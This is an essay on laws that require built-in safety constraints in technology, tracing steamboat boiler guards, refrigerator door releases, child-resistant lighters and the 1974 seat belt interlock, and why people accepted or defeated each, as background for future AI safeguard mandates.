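# Laws that require built-in constraints in technology, and what their history predicts for AI safeguards

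## How a law puts a constraint inside a machine

Most laws about behaviour forbid an act and rely on the threat of punishment to deter it. Occasionally, legislators instead order manufacturers to build a product so that the unwanted act becomes impossible or harder, or leaves a record. American cars of the 1974 model year, for instance, would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Other laws have required such devices in steam boilers, televisions, recorders and telephone networks, and lawmakers are now trying the same with artificial intelligence (AI). The AI laws are too new to have much of a track record, but the older laws have a long and mixed one.

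A built-in constraint is a part or program inside a product that prevents, limits or records some use of it, whatever the user wants at that moment. A mandate is a legal duty to fit one, and it usually falls on the manufacturer. A speed governor, for example, keeps a vehicle from exceeding a set speed, whereas a speed limit is a rule of conduct that a driver can still break at the risk of a fine. Rules requiring stronger bumpers also bind manufacturers, but a bumper doesn't restrict what drivers can do, so they have no reason to resent or remove it.

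Companies also add constraints and recorders voluntarily. The magazine essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* describes a recorder in RealJukebox, a program for copying music onto a computer, that secretly searched users' disks and reported back to its maker. When this came out, the company first defended the practice and then promised to stop. A company can drop a feature it added voluntarily, but a mandate takes away that choice.

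*Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) uses a narrower idea, the "impossibility structure", which is a government measure that makes a crime practically impossible for everybody. A device that brakes the car at a red light would qualify, but a camera that photographs every driver who runs the light does not, because the driver can still run it. Rich also excludes the breath-test lock that a court orders for a convicted drunk driver, since the conviction justifies the restriction. That lock and the same lock in every new car are both built-in constraints in the wider sense above, and they may be mechanically identical, but the political case for the second is very different because it cannot rest on a conviction.

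In *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, Cheng (2006) contrasts regulation by "fiat", a bare prohibition, with regulation by "structure", and imagines a post office that collects letters in open wicker baskets. Nosy neighbours would read each other's mail. The police could watch only a few baskets, so legislators would probably end up imposing harsh penalties on the few thieves who were caught. A steel box with a hinged opening would prevent nearly all of this without police, and any remaining thief would be easier to spot because he would need a lockpick or a cutting torch. Threats work poorly here because small offences are rarely punished. Research that Cheng cites found some deterrence when half of violations were punished, but almost no compliance when one in ten were. Manufacturers are easier to regulate because they are few, have known addresses and have money at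 stake. Cheng compares them with employers who withhold income tax, from whom governments collect far more reliably than from small businesses and farmers.

### Code as a kind of law

The best-known theory of how laws put constraints inside machines came out of an argument about the internet. A judge, Frank Easterbrook, had told a conference that a "law of cyberspace" made no more sense than a "law of the horse". The law professor Lawrence Lessig replied in *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) that cyberspace did have something general to teach, and listed four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and "architecture", the physical world as people find it or have built it. The computer equivalent of architecture is code, the software and hardware that determine what a user can do. Architecture constrains people as they act, as a brick wall does, while law and norms punish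 them afterwards.

Legislators can also work through the other three constraints. To reduce smoking, they can ban it, tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements against it, or require manufacturers to cut the nicotine. Lessig describes the nicotine rule as regulating the "code" of cigarettes, and it resembles the mandates described here. In the essay's computer example, legislators would require browser makers to add a children's mode that tells every website the user is a minor and takes a password to leave. Websites would then have to block harmful material and collect no identifying data beyond what they need to handle the request. Two companies made 90% of browsers at the time, so enforcement looked easy. Lessig offered the scheme to show that such a law was feasible, but did not endorse it.

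Some critics say this theory covers too much. Princeton CITP's *Regulation by Software* recounts an online debate in which commenters asked what makes software special if toothpicks and squeaky tennis shoes also "regulate." Limiting the theory to devices that the law requires someone to install, and that prevent something the user may want to do, answers that complaint.

The objection about discretion is harder to answer. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, points out that a program runs without human judgment and blocks the act before it happens. A speeding driver can tell a court that a passenger was bleeding to death, and the judge can take this into account even if no legislator foresaw it. Software can respond only to the facts that its programmer considered relevant beforehand. The programmer can change the rule later, but too late to help a driver it has already stopped.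 Software can also apply a rule without disclosing it, so people cannot always work out what is allowed.

Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, adds a moral worry, that people who cannot do wrong also lose the chance to do right for the right reason. The article quotes Lessig's remark that "in the well implemented system, there is no civil disobedience". Brownsword leaves the question open, but considers a compromise in which regulators use design to prevent only the gravest threats to other people and leave lesser misconduct to ordinary law. Rich's worry is more practical. He argues that citizens tolerate some prohibitions because they expect the police not to enforce them every time, and may well revolt when a machine does.

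Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, argue that a law requiring a built-in constraint still guides human choices, though the choices are those of the few people who design, own and run the technology. Legislators regulate them directly and so constrain everyone who uses it. That seems right about manufacturers, who can argue their case, sue or disobey like anybody else. But a driver with a bleeding passenger still needs an override, a deliberately designed way to suspend the constraint. Human discretion can also do harm, since, as Rich notes, police and prosecutors sometimes choose whom to pursue by race or personal dislike. A device that treats every driver alike removes that choice.

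### From the statute to the secondhand car

A mandate passes through many parties before it constrains anyone. American vehicle law is a convenient example because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explained most of this process in a 2002 letter to a firm that adapts cars for disabled people.

The chain starts with a statute, which for the seat belt interlock was the Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Congress can later narrow the statute, as it did when it forbade regulators to require the interlock. Courts can also find that an agency never had the power it claimed. Lessig notes, for example, that an appeals court held in 1998 that the Food and Drug Administration had no jurisdiction over tobacco products as customarily marketed.

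Next, the agency turns the statute into technical standards for how the equipment must perform. It can write them loosely, postpone them or make exceptions. For example, in 2001 NHTSA let businesses that modify vehicles for people with disabilities disable some required equipment, within limits and only after the first retail sale.

The next step is testing. In the European Union, a public authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and label them as compliant. According to a later notice from NHTSA, the published test procedures govern the agency's own checks. Under either system, manufacturers know the test conditions in advance, which gives a dishonest one an opportunity to cheat.

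The vehicle must meet every standard until its first retail sale, and a company that alters it before then must certify any changes that affect compliance. After the sale, dealers and repair businesses may not knowingly disable required equipment, even if the owner tells them to. At the time of the letter, the penalty was $5,000 per violation. The current U.S. Code section, *Making safety devices and elements inoperative*, also covers rental companies. The federal ban doesn't apply to owners who work on their own cars, though state law may stop them, so whether the constraint stays in place depends heavily on whether the owner will tolerate it.

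A device that one owner disables may stay disabled after the product is resold. Most mandates also apply only to new products, so old ones without the device stay in use for years. If owners replace one car in fifteen each year, only a fifth of the cars on the road will have the device three years after the rule starts.

### How mandates fail, and how to add up the loss

Failures fall into six types, and one mandate can suffer from several at once.

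- The mandate never takes effect. Legislators repeal it, a court strikes it down, or the agency never finishes the standard.
- Manufacturers fit the device and people leave it unused. The V-chip, which lets parents block television programmes by their rating, does nothing until a parent switches it on.
- Owners bypass it, which means that they find a way around it that the designers did not intend. A thief has to cut open each steel mailbox separately, whereas one person's method for defeating a program may work on every copy.
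- Manufacturers evade it. The crudest means is a defeat device, a part or program that makes a required control work less well on the road than in the official test, or switches it off.
- Manufacturers or buyers avoid it by moving to products that the law exempts. Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, treats the design of code as one of several ways in which interest groups keep their legal costs down, and the same logic applies to the design of a vehicle.
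- The device creates a new hazard. Air bags save lives and can also cause serious injuries. NHTSA's *Make Inoperative Exemptions; Retrofit On-Off Switches for Air Bags* describes the remedy, an override with paperwork: under a 1997 rule the owner files a request and certifies having read a brochure on the risks. If NHTSA agrees, it sends a letter that allows a dealer or repair shop to fit a switch. Some hazards have nothing to do with injury. Rich warns that a speed governor could easily house a tracker that records where the car goes.

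A rough sum helps to compare mandates that fail in such different ways:

realised effect ≈ possible effect × share fitted × share left active × share that work when needed − cost of false blocks

A device's possible effect is what it would achieve if every product had one, nobody switched it off and it never malfunctioned. As an invented example, suppose a device could prevent 1,000 injuries a year, 20% of products have it, users leave 60% of those devices on, and 80% of the active ones work when needed. Then 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.096, so the device prevents 96 injuries a year, under 10% of its possible effect. That figure does not subtract false blocks, which are cases where the constraint stops a legitimate use.

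None of the three shares looks disastrous alone, but multiplying them gives a small total. Making the device work every time would raise that total from 96 to 120, while fitting it to every product would raise it to 480. Breath-test locks seem to be a real example of a device limited mainly by how few are installed. Cook and Gearing wrote in a newspaper article that the locks are highly effective, despite possible bypasses, but are rarely installed in the cars of people known to drive drunk.

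The calculation probably overstates the benefit of most devices, because it assumes that the people who leave the constraint on are typical users. Often they will be the more careful users, who need it least. If the users who would otherwise cause the injuries leave only 30% of their devices on, the figure falls from 96 to 48.

Even when a device is accurate, the harm from false blocks can outweigh its benefit. Imagine 10,000 attempts to start a car, ten of them by drunk drivers. A device that catches eight of the ten and wrongly stops one sober driver in a hundred will stop about 100 sober people, roughly twelve for every drunk driver it catches. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a false block does. Rich suggests asking how often the device stops lawful conduct and what kind of conduct it stops, which seems the right way to judge that harm. A minute's delay in a driveway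 does little harm, but a filter that suppresses lawful speech does much more, and in the United States it may be unconstitutional.

### Famous failures and quiet successes

Failed mandates are easier to find than successful ones. A car that won't start makes the news and brings angry letters to Congress, but people stop noticing a device that works and bothers nobody, and after some years they no longer think of it as a law. Few people who use a steel mailbox consider that somebody once chose it over a basket. Rich mentions in a footnote that West Germany made steering-column locks compulsory on new vehicles to prevent theft. That law may well have succeeded, and such successes rarely get more attention than a footnote. Scholars have the same bias as newspapers, since a controversy gives them hearings, lawsuits and repeals to write about.

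The cases in the following sections therefore include some mundane devices on boilers, refrigerators and lighters, as well as well-known failures such as the seat belt interlock and Clipper, an encryption chip with a key held for the American government. Each case had to have left some record of what happened after lawmakers or officials acted, whether a measurement, a court case or a repeal. This requirement still biases the selection slightly toward failures, because the least eventful successes leave no record. The cases are also not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often mandates fail. They are better evidence of how mandates fail and what the surviving ones had in common.

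## Devices against accidents: steam boilers, refrigerators and lighters

Steamboats were the first products the American government regulated for safety, because their boilers kept exploding. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes an estimate of about 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848. Most of the explosions happened on the Mississippi, the Ohio and the other western rivers.

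A typical western boat had a row of long cylindrical boilers made of riveted iron about a quarter of an inch thick. Hot gas from the fire passed through the water in metal tubes called flues. According to Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, the water usually stood only an inch above the flues, and the engine drove the pump that topped it up. At a landing the engine and pump stopped, but the fire kept burning. The water boiled down, the bare flues overheated and softened, and a pressure they had previously withstood could crush them. Other boilers burst because the iron was poor or because the crew ran them too hard. Crews had some good reasons to want high pressure, since a boat that lost power in a fast current could hit rocks or another boat, but they also liked to race.

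The standard protection was a safety valve, a stopper that a weighted lever held down over a hole in the boiler. The weight determined the pressure at which the valve lifted and let steam out. For a four-square-inch hole and a limit of 110 pounds per square inch, the lever had to hold the stopper down with a force of 440 pounds. Anyone could raise that limit by adding weight, and engineers often did. Bernhardt repeats a story from 1830 about a captain who jumped onto the valve during a race and swore to beat the other boat or blow up.

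An obvious remedy was a second valve that the crew could not reach. According to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology, a Philadelphia city panel proposed this as early as 1817, but the state legislature ignored it.

A fusible plug responds to heat instead of pressure. It is a piece of metal with a low melting point, set into a hole in the boiler or a flue. Water covering the plug keeps it cool. If the water level drops and exposes the plug, it melts and steam rushes out, which relieves the pressure and warns everybody nearby. The drawback is that a riverboat then has no power until the boiler cools and somebody fits a new plug.

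### From an inspector's opinion to a list of devices

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress responded in July with the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. It required federal judges to appoint inspectors, who had to examine boilers every six months and certify their "opinion" that the boilers were sound and fit for use. The law gave no criteria for that opinion, and critics have found similar vagueness in recent AI bills. The owner paid the inspector five dollars per inspection, and Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory or fraudulent.

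The rest of the 1838 Act relied mostly on punishment. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and in a lawsuit the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. The Act also required crews to open the safety valve at every stop, but this was an instruction to the user, and some experts doubted that it was safe. James Renwick, a chemistry professor in New York, believed that opening the valve on an overheated boiler could make water foam onto hot metal and cause an explosion.

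The Steamboat Act of 1852 was much more specific. It required gauges for water and steam, a water supply that worked whether or not the boat was moving, and fusible metal on the flues. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water under pressure. The standard high-pressure boiler, 42 inches across and made of good quarter-inch iron, had to withstand 165 pounds per square inch in this test and could then run at no more than 110. Weaker boilers had lower limits. Engineers and pilots now needed licences, which inspectors could revoke. Anyone who deliberately loaded a safety valve or interfered with a warning device faced a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison.

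Federal law also adopted the locked valve, but only as an option for inspectors, who could take one valve "wholly from the control" of the crew if they thought this necessary for safety.

Pressure limits were easier to write than to enforce. Bernhardt reports that inspectors after 1852 were content if they could hold crews to 170 pounds of pressure, and that crews on the rivers usually ran at 175 to 200.

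### The Evans safety guard

The new law required the fusible metal to be applied "in a suitable manner" but did not define one. This mattered because the ordinary plug had a known flaw. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, had used federal money to test boilers under the direction of the physicist Alexander Dallas Bache. According to Invention & Technology, the tests showed that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, so that what remained melted at the wrong temperature. Bache solved this by enclosing the alloy in a tube, where heat could reach it but pressure could not.

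Cadwallader Evans, an inventor in Pittsburgh, turned this idea into a reusable device. His safety guard had a cup of alloy resting on a flue, with the end of a spindle embedded in the alloy. While solid, the alloy kept the spindle from turning. When the flue overheated, the alloy melted and the spindle turned, releasing a weight that opened a valve and let out steam. Once the boiler cooled, the alloy hardened again and the engineer could reset the device. The guard released steam without any decision by the engineer, which was a large part of its appeal to officials.

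Evans had sold about 125 guards by 1850, before any law required fusible metal. William Gouge, who joined the Treasury Department in 1854, read Evans's promotional treatise and became convinced that only the guard met the law's purpose. In April 1854 the nine supervising inspectors, who wrote the detailed rules, resolved that local inspectors must reject any device that left the alloy exposed to steam pressure. Evans held the patent on the device that most clearly qualified, though the resolution did not name him.

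Bernhardt estimates that 300 to 400 boats had guards by 1856, about half of the western fleet. He derives this from government shipments of alloy, counting one piece per guard. At least one boat, the *Princess*, had a guard on every boiler, so fewer boats may have had them.

The alloy never worked reliably enough. Chemists at the Washington Navy Yard tried to make it first, but their samples melted at temperatures corresponding to pressures up to 40 pounds apart. The Treasury then turned to James Booth, a chemist at the U.S. Mint. He finished a table of melting points in early 1855, but it only covered pressures up to 110 pounds, well below those many crews were using. In steamboat tests in 1856, alloys for higher pressures melted at least ten degrees Fahrenheit too late. Bernhardt thinks boats often carried alloys meant for lower pressures, which would explain the engineers' constant complaints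 of false alarms.

James McCord, the boiler inspector in St. Louis, collected reports from about 80 boats and found that the alloy melted at pressures 10 to 30 pounds away from the stamped figure. Gouge replied that McCord had misunderstood the device, which was supposed to react to heat rather than pressure. If the water was low, the flue would overheat while the pressure was still moderate, and the guard should go off early. Gouge's point about how the guard worked was fair, but the alloy had also failed Booth's temperature tests. The government had contributed to the confusion by stamping the alloy in pounds of pressure.

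An association of 280 engineers in St. Louis raised other objections. Its members said that they stood nearest to the boilers and would be the first to welcome a device that worked. They had already accepted examinations and licences, and asked why a machine should now override them. Many engineers and owners also feared that the government was handing Evans a monopoly. Citizens and steamboat men in Pittsburgh and Cincinnati petitioned Congress to buy the patent and make the guard free for everyone to use, apparently without success.

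Some engineers tied the guards down. An inspector in New Orleans revoked twelve engineers' licences within about a year, mostly for loading safety valves or fastening down guards and similar devices. Other inspectors were less strict. In 1855 Evans's widow Jane, who had taken over the business, complained that inspectors were certifying boats that had no properly fitted alloy. An engineer later swore that Charles Ross, a supervising inspector, had told him to fill a troublesome guard with lead. Ross denied this but agreed that he considered the guards useless.

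Nobody kept the figures that could have shown whether the guards made explosions less likely. Gouge claimed in 1856 that only four of the hundreds of boilers with guards had blown up, and that crews had tied down two of those guards. Ross claimed three years later that every high-pressure passenger boiler that had exploded in the West in the previous four years had a guard. Neither man gave explosion rates for boats with and without guards. When the *Princess* blew up in 1859, one experienced captain guessed that the crew had disabled the guards, but too little was left of the boilers to check. Bernhardt suspects that engineers kept nearly all the guards from working, which would mean that the device was never really tested on the western rivers.

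In December 1859 the Treasury Secretary, Howell Cobb, reminded the supervising inspectors that they had no power to repeal an act of Congress. They answered politely, but several repeated that the alloy was unreliable. By the early 1860s the guard was no longer in use.

Simpler devices took its place. In 1866, the *Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives of Passengers* required every steamer to have the inspector's locked valve, which had to open within two pounds of the permitted pressure. That pressure could no longer exceed 150 pounds on any boiler. Fusible metal now had to melt at or below 445°F. Steam at 150 pounds is only about 366°F, so a plug made to melt near 445°F would do so mainly when low water had left it dry, and its exact melting point mattered much less.

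A further reform in 1871, *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life on board*, put the inspection service under stronger central control and extended licensing to captains and mates. It also allowed plugs of tin, which the inspectors had wanted for years. Tin is a pure metal, so it has a single melting point and cannot separate into ingredients as an alloy can. The locked valve also remained in the law; the later code, *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, has a section on the control of safety valves.

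### Explosions before and after 1852

Langlois and colleagues tried to measure the laws' effect on the western rivers by dividing the numbers of explosions and deaths from 1825 to 1860 by estimates of the distance passengers and crew had travelled. The raw counts are misleading because river traffic grew greatly over the period.

Steamboat travel had become far safer before any effective regulation, with explosions falling from about 80 per billion person-miles in 1825 to fewer than 6 in 1851. The economists credit better workmanship and materials, closer supervision by owners, and the "doctor pump", which spread in the years just before 1852 and kept feeding water to the boilers while the boat was stopped.

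A regression separated the effect of the laws from this trend by estimating the contribution of each factor while holding the others constant. The factors were the passage of time, the average age of the fleet, crowding on board, and whether the year fell after the 1852 law. The years after that law had about 65% fewer explosions per person-mile than the other factors would predict, and about 83% fewer deaths. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. As a check, the regression was repeated with different starting dates for the 1852 law. Earlier dates showed no significant effect, and later ones showed a weaker effect than 1852.

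They also projected the pre-law trend forward. It implied 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860, while the actual figure was 2.2 in both years. If the projection is right, the law brought the improvement forward by some years, but much of it would eventually have happened anyway.

This is reasonable evidence that something changed around 1852, but it comes from one series of annual figures with no comparison group. The numbers are also small. The published rates imply about sixteen explosions in 1852, five in 1853, ten in 1854 and three in 1856. The law introduced pressure tests, licences, gauges and fusible metal all at once, so the study can't show which of them helped. The economists give most of the credit to the water-pressure test. The Evans guard cannot explain the first drop, because the Treasury began promoting it only in 1854.

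### Refrigerators and cigarette lighters

Refrigerators of the early 1950s had mechanical latches that opened only from outside. Children climbed into them while playing, often into discarded ones, and suffocated. The Refrigerator Safety Act of 1956 banned the interstate sale of new household refrigerators unless someone inside could open the door.

The government first had to find out what a trapped child would do. In *Behavior of Young Children Under Conditions Simulating Entrapment in Refrigerators* (1958), Bain, Faegre and Wyly put 201 children aged two to five into a mock refrigerator with one of six release devices. When pushing would open the door, 61% of the children pushed. When they had something to grasp, 40% tried to turn it like a doorknob. About a quarter made little or no effort to get out, so a release that depended on a deliberate action could not save every child.

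The resulting standard covered refrigerators made from the end of October 1958 onward. It required that the door open from inside, either with a push of 15 pounds or by turning a knob. Manufacturers could meet it by replacing the latch with a magnetic strip in the door seal, which also made the door easier to open from outside.

*Effectiveness of Measures to Prevent Unintentional Deaths of Infants and Children from Suffocation and Strangulation* (Kraus, 1985) found that deaths in refrigerators and freezers had declined. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the law, because some places also made owners take the doors off discarded refrigerators, and publicity about the deaths presumably made parents more careful. Old refrigerators with latches stayed in basements and dumps for decades, which would have delayed any effect of the law. Still, a child can't get locked in behind a magnetic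 strip, which makes it more plausible that the law helped than the death figures alone would.

Cigarette lighters posed a harder problem, because adults still had to be able to use them. Before regulation, lighter fires started by children under five killed well over a hundred people a year in the United States. Since July 1994 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household products, has required disposable and novelty lighters to be made so that at least 85% of the children in a test panel cannot light them.

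The panel has 100 children aged 42 to 51 months. Each child gets five minutes to try to work a substitute lighter that produces a sound or light instead of a flame. An adult then demonstrates the lighter, and the child gets another five minutes. The design passes if no more than ten children succeed and fails if nineteen or more do. If 11 to 18 succeed, a second panel is tested, and the design passes if no more than 30 of the 200 children succeed in total. The mechanism must also reset itself after every use and be hard to disable. Manufacturers can otherwise choose any design.

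Smith, Greene and Singh (2002), in *Study of the Effectiveness of the US Safety Standard for Child Resistant Cigarette Lighters*, measured the standard's effect on children under five by using older children as a comparison group. They asked selected fire departments about fires started by children playing with lighters from 1997 to 1999, and compared the answers with similar data from 1985 to 1987. Children under five started 71% of these fires in the earlier period and 48% in the later one. They estimated that the standard cut fires started by children under five by 58% relative to those started by older children, and prevented about 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998.

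This design is stronger than a plain before-and-after count because a decline in smoking, for example, should reduce fires started by both age groups and leave each group's share much the same. The comparison would mislead if something else had changed in only one group, such as older children setting more fires. The fire departments were not a random sample, and the researchers worked for the agency whose rule they were judging. Even so, any other cause would need a large effect to account for a shift of this size.

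### Why engineers resisted and householders did not

Money explains only part of the difference. Steamboat owners paid for the guards, and a replacement cost about $20, so they had a reason to complain. But the engineers who tied the guards down saved no money by doing so.

The guard's unreliability is a better explanation, but crews had been weighting ordinary safety valves for decades, even though those were simple and generally worked. A perfect alloy would therefore not have ended the tampering, but it would have deprived the engineers of their best argument. The local inspectors constantly heard about false alarms and came to agree with the engineers, and once they stopped enforcing the rule, the Treasury could do little from Washington. Crews had just as much reason to dislike the locked valve, but it used a familiar mechanism, and an inspector locked it to keep them from tampering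 with it.

The strongest explanation is that the guard took away something engineers wanted. It could release steam when they had a legitimate need for power, which was dangerous in a strong current. It also implied that they could not be trusted with their own machines. One inspector who had worked with engineers for 22 years wrote in 1862 that they took any such device as an insult to their skill. A refrigerator that opens from inside takes nothing away from its owner, so nobody has a reason to restore the latch.

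Lighters fall between the two. The child-resistant mechanism makes an adult press harder or perform an extra movement every time, and some smokers remove it. But a disposable lighter soon runs out, and a smoker who objects to the mechanism has to remove it from each new one. An engineer who tied down a guard, by contrast, could leave it that way until an inspector noticed.

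## Interlocks that stop a car from starting: seat belts and breath tests

The seat belt interlock on 1974 American cars had the same weakness as the steamboat guard, because an owner could permanently disable it. Car owners were also numerous enough to get the requirement repealed. It took effect in August 1973, and Congress abolished it fourteen months later.

NHTSA had turned to the interlock as a stopgap. Cars already had belts, but few people wore them. In cars of the 1968 to 1971 model years, 9% to 16% of drivers wore only the lap belt, and at most 6% also wore the shoulder belt. The agency preferred "passive restraints", chiefly air bags, which protect people without any action on their part. These weren't ready, so from January 1972 it let manufacturers fit a flashing light and a buzzer instead. The warning had to run for at least a minute if the car was in gear and the driver or front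 passenger was unbelted, according to *Buckling Up* (2004), a Transportation Research Board review that Congress had requested.

The buzzer's sensor detected whether the belt was out of its retractor, but not whether anybody was wearing it. Drivers soon learned to silence the buzzer permanently by leaving the belt buckled or pulled out.

The interlock closed this gap by checking the order of events. The starter motor would turn only if the driver sat down first and then pulled out or buckled the belt. A belt buckled beforehand did not count. Engineers called this "sequential logic", and it applied to the front passenger as well. The 1974 cars also had a new belt, with the shoulder strap permanently joined to the lap strap, so nobody could wear one without the other. The interlock and the new belt arrived together, which complicates every comparison between 1974 cars and older ones.

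### Belt use with the interlock

NHTSA had some encouraging evidence beforehand. In a 1971 test on government cars, 95% of the employees who drove them wore their belts. But because the cars belonged to their employer, these drivers had less freedom to tamper with them than private owners would.

Cohen and Brown (1973), in *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems*, reported a more realistic pilot with rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina. They tried four setups in turn, and counters in the trunk recorded how often the engine started and somebody pulled out the belt. Renters used the belt on 23% of trips with no warning system, 51% with the 1972 buzzer, 49% with a buzzer and sequential logic, and 56% with the full interlock. The last three figures did not differ significantly, so the pilot gave little evidence that locking the starter increased belt use more than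 a buzzer did.

The one-piece belt seemed to help. With the two systems that included it, 65% and 80% of renters said they wore the shoulder belt on more than half their trips, compared with under 10% before. These were the renters' own estimates, and only 94 people took part in the interlock phase. The 56% figure is also oddly low for a car that should not start without a belt. Either many renters got around the device, or the counters missed some belt use, such as when a driver stayed buckled while restarting the engine.

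In the pilot, nearly a third of the renters in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

At first, the interlock raised belt use much more than the buzzer had. A 1975 study by Robertson, summarised by the Transportation Research Board, compared belt use at 138 sites in and around six cities. In 1974 cars with the interlock, 59% of drivers wore at least a lap belt, against 28% in 1973 cars with the buzzer. Robertson also found that the buzzer had barely helped. Among drivers of 1972 cars, 25% wore belts with it and 23% without it.

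In a larger federal study, observers on street corners in 19 cities looked into stopped cars and noted their licence plates to confirm the model year from state records. From February to December 1974, about 67% of front-seat occupants wore belts in 1974 cars and 28% in 1973 cars. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) tracks belt use month by month and shows a steep decline in the 1974 cars. In February 1974, 76% of front-seat occupants wore at least a lap belt, but by June 1975 only 43% did.

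Even then, belt use in 1974 cars was about double the 20% that observers saw in 1973 cars that month. The board estimates that wearing a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a car crash by about 45%. At that rate, if belted and unbelted people crashed equally often and equally hard, the gap in June 1975 would mean about 11% fewer front-seat deaths. The earlier belt-use rates of 67% and 28% would have meant about 20% fewer. These rough estimates are probably too high, because the people least willing to buckle up tend to crash more, but they suggest that the device was still saving some lives after many owners had disabled it.

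Telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars help explain the decline. In *Safety Belt Interlock System*, Westefeld and Phillips (1975) found that 33% said somebody had disabled the interlock in their car, and another 13% left it working but got around it at least some of the time. The most common reasons they gave were that the belt was uncomfortable or inconvenient, that it was unnecessary on short trips, and that they disliked the whole idea. About 19% reported a malfunction, most often a car that wouldn't start even after they had buckled up. About half of those drivers still hadn't had the fault fixed.

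### An accidental experiment in 1975 cars

The repeal came partway through the 1975 model year, so manufacturers sold similar cars that year with three different seat belt systems. Early cars had the full interlock. For a short time, some cars had the starter lock disconnected but kept the sequential logic and a light and buzzer that continued until the driver buckled up. Cars made after February 1975 had only a light and buzzer that lasted four to eight seconds. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 3,153 drivers of 1975 cars, some of whom the street observers had already seen.

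| System when the car was delivered | Drivers who said they wore a belt | Interviewed drivers seen wearing one | Cars with the system still intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting light and buzzer with sequential logic, no starter lock | 70% | 65% | 80% |
| Full interlock | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| Light and buzzer for four to eight seconds | 33% | 44% | 96% |
| No working warning | 24% | 31% | not applicable |

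The interlock, the most coercive system, came second. Owners who disabled it usually disabled the warnings too, so by the time of the interview 36% of the cars delivered with it had no warning of any kind. The lasting buzzer also annoyed people, but four in five left it on. In terms of the earlier calculation, the interlock probably had the larger possible effect but lost that advantage because fewer owners left it active.

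The cars were not assigned to drivers at random. Some buyers may have asked the dealer to remove the whole system before delivery, and such people would wear belts less whichever system the car had. Drivers had also owned the interlock cars longest, about eleven months on average, which gave them more time to disconnect the device. But one extra month of ownership does not easily explain the difference in removal, 48% against 20%. Both groups of cars had the same belts and the same logic, so this difference is the best available evidence that the starter lock itself provoked people.

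### The repeal and the eight-second buzzer

TIME's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported in 1974 that House members, impressed by the volume and vehemence of the mail complaining about the interlock, had voted 339 to 49 for an amendment to end the requirement. Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974) identifies Louis Wyman, a congressman from New Hampshire, as the sponsor of the House ban.

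The ban became law that October as part of an act that also made manufacturers repair dangerous defects free of charge and called for safer school buses. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), President Gerald Ford called the interlock's aim laudable and urged everyone to wear seat belts, but described being forced to do so as an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual".

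Besides cancelling the rule, the Act barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way to meet its standard. The same ban covered any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Until 2012, the U.S. Code also exempted belt interlocks and buzzers from the rule against dealers disabling safety equipment. The reaction spread to air bags. The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), a memo to President Ford, lists among the bill's provisions a procedure for Congress to disapprove a passive restraint standard. The interlock was meant as a stopgap until passive restraints were ready, but its unpopularity made them harder to require.

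The replacement warning was almost useless. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical justification for the eight-second duration. It describes a 1976 test on rental cars at the Phoenix airport in which 13.1% of drivers with the new warning wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no warning. A light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, combined with sequential logic, did better in the same test. NHTSA had no authority to require a longer sound, as it told a petitioner who asked for better reminders in 1998.

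Manufacturers could still fit stronger devices voluntarily. On some model-year 2000 cars, Ford introduced a chime that resumed about a minute after the short warning ended and repeated for up to five minutes. The law therefore required less than Ford thought its customers would accept. An early study in Oklahoma found a 7% increase in belt use among drivers of cars with the device.

Congress removed the eight-second limit in 2012 but has only partly lifted the ban on interlocks. Under the U.S. Code (2009), a standard could not "require or allow" a manufacturer to comply by using one. The current section, the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts*, bars a standard only from requiring an interlock, so NHTSA could now offer one as a way to comply.

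The agency took more than a decade to use its new freedom over buzzers. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) requires a visual warning for as long as a front-seat occupant is unbelted, and a sound that continues whenever the car is moving at 10 km/h or more. It also adds warnings for the rear seats. The front-seat rules were due to apply from September 2026, but manufacturers asked for more time, and NHTSA postponed all the new requirements to September 2028 in an interim rule with the same title, issued in April 2026. Until then, a four-second sound still satisfies federal law. The delay probably matters less than it would have in 1975, since about 93% of 2022 models already had an audible front-seat warning of at least 90 seconds.

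### Why drivers rejected it

Ford blamed the interlock's intrusiveness, and evidence from the 1975 cars supports that explanation. The board puts more weight on haste. NHTSA imposed the interlock without extensive trials, and the board could find only one study that the agency had funded in advance, in Fayetteville. Cohen and Brown published the results in April 1973, after the agency had issued the rule and four months before manufacturers had to comply. More time might have produced better sensors. It's less clear that a delay would have changed the agency's mind, because the pilot had already shown how many people would disconnect the system, and Cohen and Brown still concluded that voluntary belt use might not be enough.

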